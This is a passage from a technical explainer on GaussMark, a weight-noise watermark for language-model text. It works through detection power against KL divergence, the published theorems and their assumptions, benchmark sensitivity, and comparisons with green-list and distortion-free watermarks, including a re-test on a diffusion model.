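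Zhao and colleagues timed detection on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre graphics processor, using texts of 200 tokens. GaussMark took 18 milliseconds per text with Llama-2-7B and 26 with Qwen3-4B-Base, while three sampling-time watermarks took between 35 and 176 milliseconds. The difference probably reflects the software as much as the methods, since one of the three was the green-list watermark, whose detector only counts tokens. Generation was also slightly faster with GaussMark, at 2.4 seconds for 200 tokens from Llama-2-7B compared with 2.6 to 2.9 for the sampling-time schemes. Memory is a more serious constraint than time. Testing 64 texts at once with Qwen3-4B-Base took about 108 gigabytes.

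A GaussMark detector needs a private copy of a full language model, whereas a green-list detector can run on a laptop. Anyone who obtained the base weights could recover the key and delete the watermark. They could also compute ψ and use it to edit a machine-written text until it passes as human, or a human-written one until the test flags it. A school or newspaper therefore can't run the test on its own. Bakshi and colleagues suggest for their own scheme that the developer offer detection as an online service, which would also suit GaussMark. Outsiders would have to trust the developer to run the test honestly and to have drawn the key at random.

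The detector usually doesn't know the prompt either. In theory, g should be the gradient of the text's log-probability given the prompt, because the model generated the text in response to that prompt. Without the prompt, the developer computes the gradient as if there were none. This distorts the first few tokens most, since later tokens have the earlier text as context. For example, the third paragraph of an essay mostly makes sense without the assignment.

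A missing prompt can lower detection power, but the false positive rate stays exact because the gradient still doesn't depend on the key. Zhao and colleagues ran all their tests without prompts, so their detection figures include this loss.

### The dispute over distortion-free watermarks

GaussMark changes the model's output probabilities. Distortion-free watermarks are designed to preserve them, so they put the watermark in the random numbers that the sampling program uses. In OpenAI's Gumbel-max scheme, the program combines a secret key with the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability under the model. If the numbers behave as random, the program picks each token with probability exactly p. The detector recomputes the numbers and checks whether the tokens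 in the text have unusually high values of r. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Kuditipudi and colleagues, develops a watermark that tolerates some inserted and deleted words by using a measure of edit distance to match the text to the key.

This approach is attractive mainly because its guarantee covers untested uses. If each response, averaged over the key, has the same distribution as before, average quality can't fall on any task. A developer using GaussMark has to test for damage from the noise, and tests can miss some of it. Zhao and colleagues themselves warn that perplexity and similar measures don't reliably predict how much a watermark hurts performance on practical tasks. Bakshi and colleagues add that GaussMark can be difficult to set up because the weights and noise strength have to be chosen carefully for each model.

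Block and colleagues object to token-level watermarks for practical reasons, including slower generation and poor robustness, and attribute many of these problems to the watermarks' neglect of the structure of text. They report that GaussMark can work with "essentially no loss in model quality". In their plain-language summary, they say that the method does not harm quality, a stronger claim than any set of benchmarks could establish. Zhao and colleagues argue that changing a model's output distribution need not make its text worse, because large models have broad regions of weight settings that produce about equally good text even where their output distributions differ measurably. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a random step from the base weights will stay inside such a region.

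Distortion-free schemes can also distort text in practice. On news continuations from Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhao and colleagues found that Gumbel-max text had almost the same perplexity as unwatermarked text (4.89 against 4.92), but 18 percent of its three-token sequences were repeats, compared with 4 percent without the watermark. The secret numbers depended on the previous four tokens, so whenever the same four tokens came up again with similar probabilities, the program tended to pick the same next token, and the text could fall into a loop. The distortion-free guarantee holds only for draws with fresh random numbers, so it breaks down over a long text that reuses them. But Google's SynthID, which Zhao and colleagues also class as distortion-free, had a repetition rate of 4 percent in the same test.

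*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) points out that a watermark can leave output probabilities unchanged and still be easy to remove. Researchers continue to work on such watermarks. The paper cites bundle sampling, a 2026 method by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that preserves the output distribution exactly, and another method by Bahri and Wieting that needs only sampled text from the model.

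For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, a well-built distortion-free scheme seems safer, because the developer doesn't have to guess which kinds of damage to test for. Such a scheme won't work for an open-weight model, because users choose their own random numbers. GaussMark is not distortion-free, even on average over keys. A key ξ and its negative −ξ are equally likely, so changes in the output probabilities that are proportional to the noise cancel on average, but changes proportional to σ² generally remain.

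## How detection power and distortion grow with the noise

GaussMark's false positive rate is the same at every noise scale σ, so a developer choosing σ only has to weigh detection power against distortion, both of which grow with σ. Their growth rates are easiest to work out in a model much simpler than a language model.

### A text made of numbers

Suppose a "text" y is a list of d numbers, and the base model has d weights, θ. The model produces each number by adding independent standard Gaussian noise to the corresponding weight, so y ~ N(θ, I). No language model works this way, but Block et al. and Zhao et al. both use the example because the calculation is short.

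The log-probability of y is −½‖y − θ‖² plus a constant, so the log-likelihood gradient is g = y − θ. The watermarked model produces y = θ + ξ + ε, where ε is the fresh noise. The gradient is then ξ + ε, and the test statistic becomes

ψ = (‖ξ‖² + ⟨ξ, ε⟩) / (σ‖ξ + ε‖).

When d is large, most of this is nearly constant from one draw to the next. ‖ξ‖² is a sum of d squares that average σ², so it is close to σ²d. The entries of ξ + ε have variance 1 + σ², so the length ‖ξ + ε‖ is close to √(d(1 + σ²)). The term ⟨ξ, ε⟩ averages zero. Putting these together, ψ centres near

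σ²d / (σ√(d(1 + σ²))) = σ√d / √(1 + σ²).

The term ⟨ξ, ε⟩ scatters ψ around this centre with a standard deviation of about 1 when σ is small.

The January 2025 preprint by Block and colleagues has σ² instead of σ in the numerator of this result, because the proof leaves out the statistic's division by σ. Zhao and colleagues give σ, which agrees with the algebra above. The error matters most when the noise is faint. With d = 10,000 and σ = 0.05, the correct centre is 5, well above the threshold of 2.33 for a 1 percent false positive rate. Using σ² would give a centre of 0.25 and wrongly imply that the test rarely detects the watermark.

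The distortion is simpler still. Two Gaussian distributions with unit variance and centres ξ apart have a KL divergence of ‖ξ‖²/2, which averages σ²d/2 over keys. For small σ, then, the watermark shifts ψ by

σ√d = √(2·KL),

and with a threshold of z,

power ≈ Φ(√(2·KL) − z).

With 10,000 marked weights, these formulas give:

| σ | Centre of ψ | Expected KL (nats) | Power at a 1% false positive rate | Power at 0.01% |
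|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 37% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 3 | 4.5 | 75% | 24% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 8 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 12.5 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.06 | 6 | 18 | 99.99% | 99% |

Doubling the noise doubles the shift but quadruples the divergence, so the last few points of power require a large increase in divergence. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the first 4.5 nats of divergence bring power to 75 percent, but once power reaches 95 percent, another 4.5 nats raise it only to 99.6 percent.

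### The detection budget

The power formula can be run backwards, to find how much divergence a test needs. For 99 percent power at a 1 percent false positive rate, the centre of ψ has to lie 2.33 above the threshold, which is itself 2.33. The shift is then 4.65, and the divergence is 4.65²/2, or about 10.8 nats. Other targets need:

| False positive rate | KL for 50% power | KL for 90% power | KL for 99% power |
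|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 nats | 4.3 nats | 7.9 nats |
| 1% | 2.7 nats | 6.5 nats | 10.8 nats |
| 0.01% | 6.9 nats | 12.5 nats | 18.3 nats |

A much stricter test needs surprisingly little extra noise. At 99 percent power, a developer who wants a hundredth as many false accusations needs about 1.7 times the divergence, which takes 1.3 times the noise.

These budgets are for the whole text, so 10.8 nats comes to 0.054 nats per token over 200 tokens and 0.011 over 1,000. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, meeting that budget would take a shift in the odds from 50–50 to about 66–34 over 200 tokens, or to about 57–43 over 1,000.

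### From the Gaussian model to a language model

The *Fisher information matrix* F measures how strongly a language model's output distribution responds to small changes in the marked weights. It is the average of ggᵀ over texts from the base model. Its trace, tr F, is the sum of its diagonal entries and equals the average of ‖g‖².

Over texts from the base model, the gradient averages zero. Adding the key to the weights moves that average to about Fξ, which makes the average inner product with the key about ξᵀFξ. The KL divergence is about half of the same quantity, ½ξᵀFξ. Because the key's entries are independent with variance σ², ξᵀFξ averages σ² tr F. The gradient's typical length is √(tr F), and so

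shift in ψ ≈ σ² tr F / (σ√(tr F)) = σ√(tr F), expected KL ≈ σ² tr(F)/2.

In the Gaussian model, F is the identity matrix and tr F is d, which gives the earlier results. The shift is still √(2·KL), regardless of F. A developer who marks four times as many equally sensitive weights with half the noise gets the same shift and the same divergence.

This is a first-order calculation, and it holds under four conditions:

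- The noise changes the output probabilities only slightly, so that the approximations for the average gradient and the KL divergence are accurate.
- No handful of directions dominates F. If one does, the shift depends heavily on how the key happens to fall in those directions.
- Texts have gradients of similar length.
- The detector computes the gradient with the prompt that the model was given.

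The last condition fails in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who test without prompts. A rough check against their figures makes the third doubtful too. On 200-token news continuations from Qwen3-4B-Base, GaussMark's median p-value was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a ψ of 3.67. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1 around that value, the test would catch 91 percent of the texts at a 1 percent false positive rate, but it caught 78.8 percent. A standard deviation of about 1.7 would fit both figures, so some texts carry much less evidence than the median and others much more.

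To first order, watermarked texts with gradient length ‖g‖ score σ‖g‖ on average. A developer could therefore estimate the power before adding any noise by measuring gradient lengths on the base model's text, as long as the estimate uses the whole spread of lengths. Using only the average can make the estimate badly wrong. In the earlier case of a model whose noise leaves no trace in half of its texts, suppose the other half diverge by 21.6 nats each. The average is then 10.8 nats, which would give 99 percent power if every text diverged equally, but the test catches only about 50 percent of all texts.

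### Length and entropy

A text's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. In text from the base model, each token's gradient averages zero regardless of the preceding tokens, so the cross terms average to zero and tr F is a sum of per-token terms. If every token contributes about equally, the divergence over T tokens is proportional to σ²T and the shift is proportional to σ√T. With four times as much text, half the noise gives the same detection power.

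Zhao and colleagues measured power at several lengths with a model that they had trained to strengthen the GaussMark signal. They kept the key and the prompts fixed. The last column below takes the shift that explains the result at 50 tokens and scales it by √T:

| Tokens | Measured power at a 1% false positive rate | Power predicted from the 50-token result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.4% | – |
| 100 | 73.6% | 74% |
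| 200 | 96.4% | 97% |
| 300 | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 400 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 99.0% | over 99.9% |

The square-root rule fits very well up to 200 tokens for a rule with only one fitted number. Beyond that, the test misses more texts than the rule predicts. At 500 tokens it still misses about 1 percent, while the rule predicts almost none. This is probably because some texts stay predictable however long they get, and later tokens add less evidence. The share of repeated three-token sequences rose from 1 percent at 50 tokens to 8 percent at 500, and perplexity fell from 6.50 to 3.75.

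Predictable text carries less evidence because a small change in a logit hardly changes the probabilities when one token is near-certain. If there are two possible tokens and the base model gives one of them probability p, the Fisher information about that token's logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when p is 99 percent, so one even choice provides about as much evidence as 25 near-certain ones. The divergence shrinks by the same factor, so boilerplate adds almost nothing to either the evidence or the distortion.

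Most of the budget therefore falls on the open choices. If only a fifth of the positions in a 200-token text are open, each has to carry about 0.27 nats, which would turn an even choice into roughly 85–15. In short or formulaic text, a watermark can be faint on average but strong at the few positions where the model has a real choice.

Sampling temperature changes the entropy directly. The program divides the logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In the same set-up, Zhao and colleagues detected 94.2 percent of texts at temperature 0.5, 96.4 percent at 0.7 and 98.2 percent at 1.0. Detection improved with temperature, as expected, but raising the temperature only to help the watermark would not be worthwhile, because perplexity rose from 5.04 at 0.7 to 12.36 at 1.0.

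### What the papers prove

The published theorems put bounds on power and distortion instead of approximating them, and for that they need assumptions about the model.

Block and colleagues prove a power guarantee for *linear-softmax* models. Given a prompt x, such a model assigns each whole response y a probability proportional to exp⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, where φ is a fixed list of features. Zhao and colleagues describe this as an approximation to a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with all but the last layer frozen.

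In a linear-softmax model, the log-likelihood ratio of a text is exactly

⟨ξ, g⟩ − K,

where K is the KL divergence of the base model from the watermarked one, with the average taken over the base model's outputs. K depends on the key but not on the text. In the three-token example of the previous section, it is the 1.26 by which the exact ratio fell short of the inner product. For a given key and prompt, then, no test separates the two models' texts better than one that ranks them by ⟨ξ, g⟩.

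The test misses a text only if ⟨ξ, g⟩ is below zσ‖g‖. For such a text, the likelihood ratio is at most exp(zσ‖g‖ − K), so the watermarked model produces it at most that many times as often as the base model. If no gradient is longer than B, the miss rate is therefore at most exp(zσB − K), which is tiny once K is well above zσB. The guarantee by Block and colleagues also leads to a condition on the length of the gradient.

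The linear-softmax assumption fails in real transformers when the noise is added to an inner layer, because the features that later layers compute then depend on the marked weights. Transformers also convert scores into probabilities at every token, not once for the whole response, so the amount to subtract varies from text to text.

For distortion, Zhao and colleagues prove that

expected KL ≤ Cσ²d.

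The KL divergence is zero when the noise is zero, and it can't be negative, so its slope there is also zero. If its curvature never exceeds M in any direction, the divergence is at most M‖ξ‖²/2. Averaging over keys gives a bound of Mσ²d/2, so C is M/2. This proof needs weaker assumptions than the power theorems. The model must be smooth, and the curvature limit only has to hold in the region that the noise is likely to reach.

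The theorem's bound is loose because it treats every direction as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive one. Sensitivity here means curvature, which at the base weights is the Fisher information. Suppose that 1,000 directions in a matrix of 45 million weights have curvature 1 and the rest have none. The first-order estimate of the divergence is then 500σ², while the bound is 22.5 million σ². Zhao and colleagues add that M could in the worst case grow exponentially with the network's depth, though they read the GaussMark experiments as evidence of much milder growth, especially in later layers. The bound shows that distortion rises no faster than σ², but a developer can't use it to predict how much distortion to expect.

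Their power theorem replaces the linear-softmax assumption with *strong concavity*: for every text, the log-probability as a function of the marked weights curves downwards by at least η in every direction. The miss rate is then at most

(1 + ησ²)^(−d/2) · E[exp(zσ‖g‖)],

where the average E runs over texts from the base model. In the Gaussian model, η is 1. With 10,000 marked weights and a 1 percent false positive rate, the theorem guarantees 99 percent power from about 19 nats, against the 10.8 that are actually enough. That is quite good for a general bound.

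For small σ, the first factor is about exp(−ησ²d/2), and in the Gaussian model the exponent is just the KL divergence. The miss rate falls quickly as this divergence grows, but a larger d improves detection only by increasing the divergence. This weakens the contrast Zhao and colleagues draw between the first factor, which falls exponentially with d, and the loss of quality, which grows only as σ²d.

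No practical language model satisfies strong concavity. If the log-probability of every text curves downwards by at least η everywhere, then moving the weights far enough in any direction drives the probability of every text towards zero. This is impossible for a model with a limit on response length, because it has a finite number of possible responses and their probabilities must add up to one. Requiring the curvature only near the base weights helps little. Averaged over the base model's texts, the downward curvature equals the Fisher information, so η can't exceed the Fisher information in the least sensitive direction. That minimum is probably close to zero in a matrix of 45 million weights, which makes the guarantee empty. Zhao and colleagues call strong concavity an idealisation that they have not established for transformers.

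In *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Abdalla and Vershynin (2025) similarly object that the theory behind a related scheme, which adds Gaussian noise to the logits, is only partly rigorous and relies on strong assumptions such as nearly uniform token probabilities. For the weight watermarks in use, the exact false positive rate has been proved, but detection power has to be measured.

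### When the noise is too large

In the Gaussian model, more noise always makes detection easier, and the centre of ψ keeps rising towards a ceiling of √d. In the first noise sweeps on language models, however, detection power fell again at large σ.

One cause is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so once the noise has made a token nearly certain at some position, increasing the noise adds almost no evidence there.

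The gradient also describes the effect of the noise less accurately as the noise grows. The detector computes it at the base weights, where it describes the effect of a small change. With large noise, the later layers receive inputs unlike those they had in training, and their response is no longer close to linear. The text still changes, but less and less in the direction Fξ that the detector tests for.

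Damaged text then increases the denominator of ψ. When the base model gives a token probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p, which is close to 0 for a likely token and close to 1 for a very unlikely one. A broken model writes many tokens that are very unlikely under the base model, which lengthens the gradient in directions unrelated to the key. If the gradient becomes three times as long and the inner product stays the same, ψ drops to a third, say from 6 to 2, which is below the 1 percent threshold.

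The size of the weights is a poor guide to how much noise is too much. Zhao and colleagues measure σ relative to the typical size of the marked weights, and their main GaussMark settings are 1.0 for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.2 for Llama-2-7B, so the noise is at least as large as the weights it is added to. The models still write well, presumably because the noise affects one matrix in one layer and the rest of the network is unchanged. The change in the output probabilities is what has to be small. For the Qwen model, the median score of 3.67 would imply a divergence of about 6.7 nats over 200 tokens, or a modest 0.034 per token, if the first-order formula applied. But the formula assumes that the change is small, so this is a consistency check and not a measurement. A developer can measure the divergence directly by scoring the watermarked model's text under both the watermarked and original models.

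### What can improve at a fixed divergence

To first order, the shift is √(2·KL) no matter which weights the developer marks. This also holds when the noise is stronger in some directions than others, provided the detector divides by the matching standard deviation. It leaves open whether a cleverer scheme could detect more from the same divergence.

If a detector flags 99 percent of watermarked texts and 1 percent of the base model's texts, the divergence between those two sets of answers is 0.98 × ln 99, or 4.5 nats. The divergence between the texts must be at least as large, because the detector computes its answer from the text. Any watermark with a fixed key therefore needs at least 4.5 nats on average to meet this target. Gaussian noise needs 10.8, so a better scheme could reduce the divergence by at most a factor of 2.4. At a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, the minimum is 9.1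 nats and Gaussian noise needs 18.3, so the possible reduction is at most a factor of 2.

A model at the floor would have to write exactly like the base model, except that 99 percent of its texts would fall in a secret set that contains only 1 percent of the base model's texts. Small changes to the weights are very unlikely to produce such a model.

Training that penalises divergence from the base model doesn't seem to help either. In the linear-softmax case, Zhao and colleagues derive the distribution that best balances the average of ⟨ξ, g⟩ against KL divergence from a chosen reference. If the reference is the base model, that distribution is the base model with a multiple of the key added to its weights, which is GaussMark with a different σ.

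MarkTune also trains a GaussMark version of Qwen3-4B-Base to raise ψ, with a penalty on divergence from the base model. Detection power rose from 78.8 percent with plain GaussMark to 79.6 percent, at about the same perplexity (5.16 and 5.09, respectively). That difference is well within chance for 500 prompts. The result agrees with the formula but doesn't test it directly, because the comparison held perplexity fixed rather than KL. The standard version of MarkTune omits this penalty and performs much better.

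Detection could still improve at a fixed divergence. Spreading the divergence more evenly over texts would make more of them detectable, and a detector with access to the prompt would lose less detection power. Any further improvement would have to come from changing how each nat of divergence affects the output.

Suppose first that the base model matched human writing perfectly, and that quality meant how well the watermarked model predicts human text. The loss in quality would then approximately equal the KL divergence. A divergence of 0.054 nats per token would raise perplexity on human text by about 5.6 percent, regardless of which weights the developer marked.

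Both assumptions are false, because base models are imperfect and equal divergences can do very different amounts of harm. If noise in one layer mostly swaps synonyms and noise in another mostly alters digits, a divergence of 10.8 nats from either layer lets the test detect about 99 percent of texts, but only noise in the second layer causes the model to make arithmetic errors.

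## What the first noise sweeps measured, 2025

A developer has to run experiments to find out how much noise a particular language model tolerates. Block and colleagues ran such experiments for GaussMark on three open-weight models: Meta's Llama3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, and Phi3.5-Mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. To measure detection, they had the watermarked models continue 1,000 news prompts and repeated the test with three keys.

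### How they chose the noise

A GaussMark setting consists of a layer, a matrix within that layer and a noise variance σ². Block and colleagues swept over all three. They rejected settings that caused a statistically significant loss on benchmarks, then picked those with the strongest detection from the rest.

The chosen variances ranged from 10⁻⁵ through 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, or a σ of about 0.003, 0.017 and 0.032. A noise scale that suits one model can therefore be ten times too strong or too weak for another. The first-order theory allows for this because the divergence depends on σ² tr F, not on σ² alone. For the faintest and strongest settings to cause the same divergence, the matrix with the faintest noise would have to be 100 times as sensitive as the one with the strongest.

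This way of choosing settings is sensible engineering, but it makes the evidence about quality harder to interpret. Detection improves with noise up to a point, so picking the most detectable of the surviving settings favours the strongest noise whose damage is too small for the benchmarks to detect. A developer with much larger benchmarks could detect smaller losses, and so would reject some of those settings and end up with less noise and weaker detection. The chosen settings also show no significant loss partly because any setting that did was excluded.

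If a noise setting truly lowers a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 80 to 77 percent, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level would miss the drop about half the time. The full test has only 1,319 problems, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

### Detection on news text

Detection improves with text length, as the square-root rule predicts. Much of the paper uses a 5 percent false positive rate, which makes the results look stronger than they would at 1 percent. If ψ scatters around its centre with a standard deviation of 1, a test that catches 90 percent of watermarked texts at a 5 percent false positive rate catches about 73 percent at a 1 percent rate, and a test that catches 95 percent catches about 83 percent.

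A thousand prompts are enough to measure one key's detection rate precisely. At a true rate of 90 percent, the standard error is about one percentage point. Three keys give a much less precise estimate of how much the rate varies between keys, which matters because a developer releases a model with only one key. The variation should be small if the noise acts through many directions in weight space, but it could be large if a few directions dominate the model's response.

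Watermarks are also easier to detect in news continuations, which leave more choices open than a worked solution to a mathematics problem does. The detection rates on news and the GSM8K scores therefore can't be treated as results for the same kind of text.

### Too little noise and too much

In the sweeps over σ, the p-values are poor with very little noise, improve as σ grows, and get worse again when σ becomes too large. This pattern is clearest in the gate matrix, one of the feedforward matrices, in layer 10 of Llama3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K falls as σ rises.

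The improvement is steep at first because the p-value shrinks much faster than the shift in ψ grows. If ψ centres on 1, the median p-value is 0.16. Doubling the noise moves the centre to about 2 and the median p-value to 0.023. Doubling it again moves the centre to 4 and the median to about 0.00003, as long as the first-order theory still holds.

Past the turning point, more noise worsens both detection and output quality. Any setting there is a bad choice, because a lower noise level gives the same detection with less damage. A developer who tests a single setting and gets a poor p-value therefore can't tell from that number whether to add or remove noise. They can usually tell from a benchmark score, because a model with too little noise still does arithmetic correctly.

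Block and colleagues offer only a conjecture about why detection starts to decline. The p-value depends only on the ratio of the inner product to the gradient's length, so it can't show whether the linear approximation behind ψ has failed, damaged text has lengthened the gradient, or probabilities have reached their limits.

A developer could tell these causes apart with two measurements that take little compute. The first is the gradient's length ‖g‖, which would rise sharply if broken text were the problem. The second is the full log-likelihood ratio, which takes one extra pass through the watermarked model. If ψ falls while this ratio keeps growing, the text still contains plenty of evidence that the linear test is missing. If ψ and the ratio both level off, the extra noise has stopped adding evidence.

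### How large a loss the benchmarks could miss

The claim of "essentially no loss in model quality" rests mainly on GSM8K, SuperGLUE and AlpacaEval. SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge pairs of responses to general instructions.

The table below shows how large a loss each test could miss, based on the sizes of the public test sets. The calculation assumes 80 percent accuracy on SuperGLUE and GSM8K, and independent scores for the base and watermarked models. For AlpacaEval, it assumes that the judge compares the two models directly, so a win rate of 50 percent means equal quality.

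| Test | Size | Standard error of one score | True loss that the test misses half the time | True loss that the test catches 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, average of eight tasks | About 60 to 10,000 questions per task | 1.0 points | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 problems | 1.1 points | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 805 prompts | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 4.9 points |

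A three-point loss on GSM8K matters because a model that used to get 20 percent of the problems wrong now gets 23 percent wrong, which is 15 percent more errors. The test would need about 25,000 problems to detect a one-point loss 80 percent of the time.

Comparing the two models problem by problem would make the measured difference more precise without adding problems to the test. The same problems are hard for both models, and that shared variation cancels when one counts only the problems that exactly one model gets right. If there are 132 of these, a tenth of the test, the standard error of the difference drops from 1.6 points to about 0.9.

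The full sweep is also underused as evidence. If the loss in accuracy is proportional to the divergence, it is proportional to σ². Halving the noise from a setting that lowers accuracy by 12 points would then leave a loss of 3 points, which a single comparison would miss about half the time. A curve fitted through the whole sweep could show such a loss even if no individual point near the chosen setting differs significantly from the base model. A quadratic is nearly flat near zero, so an apparently flat stretch at low noise is poor evidence that the noise does not reduce accuracy.

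### The cross-entropy result

Block and colleagues also report cross-entropy, the logarithm of each model's perplexity on existing text. This measure is more sensitive because every token in the test contributes to it, whereas even a long GSM8K solution counts only once, as right or wrong.

For Llama3.1-8B, the watermark raised the cross-entropy from 2.1709 to 2.2331. Perplexity rose from 8.77 to 9.33, or about 6 percent. The gap is about three standard errors if the two measurements are treated as independent samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

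The evidence is probably stronger than that. If both models scored the same texts, most of the uncertainty comes from some texts being harder to predict than others, which affects both scores alike. If the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across texts, the standard error of the difference would be a tenth as large, and the gap would be about thirty standard errors.

The size of the rise also fits the theory. If the base model matched human writing perfectly, the rise would roughly equal the divergence per token. Over 200 tokens, 0.062 nats per token adds up to 12.4 nats, enough in the Gaussian model for a shift of 5 and a detection power of 99.6 percent at a 1 percent false positive rate. This isn't a prediction of GaussMark's power, because real models don't match human writing perfectly and texts differ in how much evidence they carry. But it suggests that the rise isn't due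 to a badly chosen matrix, since a watermark that works on a page of text has to change the probabilities by roughly this much.

Cross-entropy can't show whether a 6 percent rise in perplexity matters to users. The benchmark results indicate that any damage on the tasks tested is at most a few points, but they can't rule out damage smaller than that.

"Essentially no loss" is therefore a fair description of the benchmark results but too strong a description of the model. Block and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that the method does not harm quality, which conflicts with their own cross-entropy figures for Llama. They kept "essentially no loss" in the abstract of the July 2025 conference version.

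### GaussMark beside the green list

Block and colleagues also compared GaussMark with green-list watermarks at two strengths. They measured detection, win rates in preference comparisons, and detection after roundtrip translation, in which software translates the text into another language and back. Using two strengths is fairer than using one, because a researcher could set a single strength high enough for the green-list watermark to beat GaussMark on detection, or low enough for it to win on quality.

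A short calculation shows where the methods could differ. If a green list covers half the vocabulary and its tokens hold half the probability at a given position, adding δ = 1 to their logits raises their share to 73 percent, at a divergence of 0.111 nats. Over T such positions, the expected count of green tokens is 0.46√T standard deviations above chance. For the same divergence, the formula for Gaussian noise, √(2·KL), gives 0.47√T. The green list and GaussMark therefore provide almost the same detection strength per nat of divergence on open choices.

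The green-list detector and GaussMark differ on predictable text. Suppose only 40 of 200 tokens are open choices and the other 160 are nearly certain. The green-list detector counts all 200 equally, so the 160 tokens add chance variation and no signal. The shift in its test statistic drops to 1.3 standard deviations, and it catches about 15 percent of texts at a 1 percent false positive rate. GaussMark's gradient is small at tokens that are nearly certain under the base model, so its test automatically gives them little weight. With the same total divergence of 4.4 nats, its shift would be 3.0 standard deviations, and it would catch about 74 percent of texts at the same false positive rate.

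A green-list detector that ran the base model, as GaussMark's does, could also give less weight to predictable tokens and recover most of the difference. The 74 percent figure assumes that the first-order theory holds exactly, which it doesn't in a real transformer.

Roundtrip translation makes both watermarks harder to detect because the translation software chooses most of the final words independently of the key. A green-list hit survives only if a token and the one before it are both unchanged. GaussMark doesn't depend on particular pairs of tokens, so its signal can in principle survive in whatever remains of the original choices, such as the content and order of ideas, though these are a small part of what the noise influenced. Block and colleagues claim only that GaussMark is "relatively robust to corruption".

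### The re-test on a diffusion language model

In September 2025, another group measured GaussMark's trade-off on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025, *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*). A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, in almost any order. An ordinary green list is hard to apply to such a model, because the token that determines a position's list may not exist yet when the model fills in that position.

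The paper's own scheme adapts a green list to this setting. When the previous token has not been chosen yet, the sampling program averages over the green lists that the token's likely values would produce. It also favours tokens that make their neighbours more likely to be green. The detector still counts green tokens.

Gloaguen and colleagues generated 600 responses, each 150 to 300 tokens long, to questions and instructions, some of them about finance. They varied the watermark strength, set by σ in GaussMark and δ in their own scheme, and plotted the detection rate at a 1 percent false positive rate against the text's log perplexity. Their scheme had a higher detection rate at equal perplexity. This comparison is fairer than one between two hand-picked settings because it covers a range of strengths for both methods.

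The LLaDA test probably makes GaussMark look worse than it could be, because it varied only σ and not where the noise was added. Gloaguen and colleagues added the noise to the up-projection matrix of block 28 because Block and colleagues, who had searched for their settings, had used that matrix in a Llama model with the same architecture. But LLaDA has different weights, and the best place for the noise varies from model to model.

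The detector is a bigger concern. GaussMark needs the gradient of the text's log-probability, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model because the model could have filled in the text in so many orders. Gloaguen and colleagues instead fed the finished text to the model once and used the probabilities it assigned to the tokens. But the model can see those tokens in the finished text, whereas during generation it had to predict them from partly masked text. The gradient of this substitute may therefore point in a rather different direction from the one in which the noise pushed the text. Averaging gradients over many randomly masked copies would be closer to the original test but would take more compute.

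Using a substitute doesn't affect the false positive rate, because its gradient is still independent of the key. But the formula in the paper divides by the length of the log-probability instead of the length of its gradient, which would not give a standard normal score. This looks like a misprint, so anyone reproducing the result should check the code.

Gloaguen and colleagues also call GaussMark's detection "prohibitively expensive", since it needs a full forward pass and part of a backward pass. These passes take far more computation than counting tokens. But Zhao and colleagues' timings suggest that a developer running a detection service for an ordinary language model could easily run them.

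The sampling-time scheme also reduced output quality, despite its better trade-off curve. At the recommended strength of δ = 4, it caught 99 percent of LLaDA's texts, but log-perplexity rose from 1.56 to 1.90, a 40 percent increase in perplexity. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 59.4 to 56.0 percent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it fell from 65.0 to 55.1 percent, a loss far too large to be due to chance. The 40 percent increase in perplexity isn't comparable to GaussMark's 6 percent on Llama, because it was measured by an outside model on generated text, while GaussMark's figure is the watermarked model's own perplexity on existing text.

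In another experiment, which bears on how to measure distortion, Gloaguen and colleagues ran two versions of their scheme, one with the same δ at every position and one with the same KL divergence at every position. At equal perplexity, the watermark was much harder to detect in the version with fixed divergence. To explain this, they consider two equally good, equally likely tokens, one of them green. Always choosing the green one would not harm the text, but a limit on the divergence prevents it.

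Fixing the divergence also lowers quality at predictable positions. Where one token is nearly certain, the program has to apply a very large δ to reach the fixed divergence, and this introduces tokens that don't fit. Noise in the weights behaves more like a fixed δ. It shifts the logits by an amount that doesn't depend on how certain the model is, so most of the divergence occurs where several tokens are plausible and a different word is least likely to be a mistake.

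## Choosing which weights receive the noise

A developer can try to improve the trade-off by keeping the noise random but changing which weights receive it. The same divergence does more harm in some parts of a model than in others, so some matrices should be better for watermarking. To find them, Block and colleagues tested one layer at a time, then confined the noise to part of a matrix.

### How much noise each layer tolerates

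The noise went into the feedforward layers. Each has an up matrix and a gate matrix, which together set the values of the intermediate units, and a down matrix, which carries those values back to the rest of the model. In Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the middle layers tolerated the most noise before GSM8K scores fell, and layers near either end tolerated much less. Phi3.5-Mini tolerated more noise than either model. The evidence on early layers is limited because the lowest layer tested in Llama and Phi was layer 10 of 32.

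High tolerance isn't enough to make a layer a good choice, since a layer that ignores the noise also leaves little trace of it in the text. The useful comparison is between settings with similar detection. The Phi sweep contains several with a median p-value of about 0.0001 (the unwatermarked model scores 84.2 percent on GSM8K):

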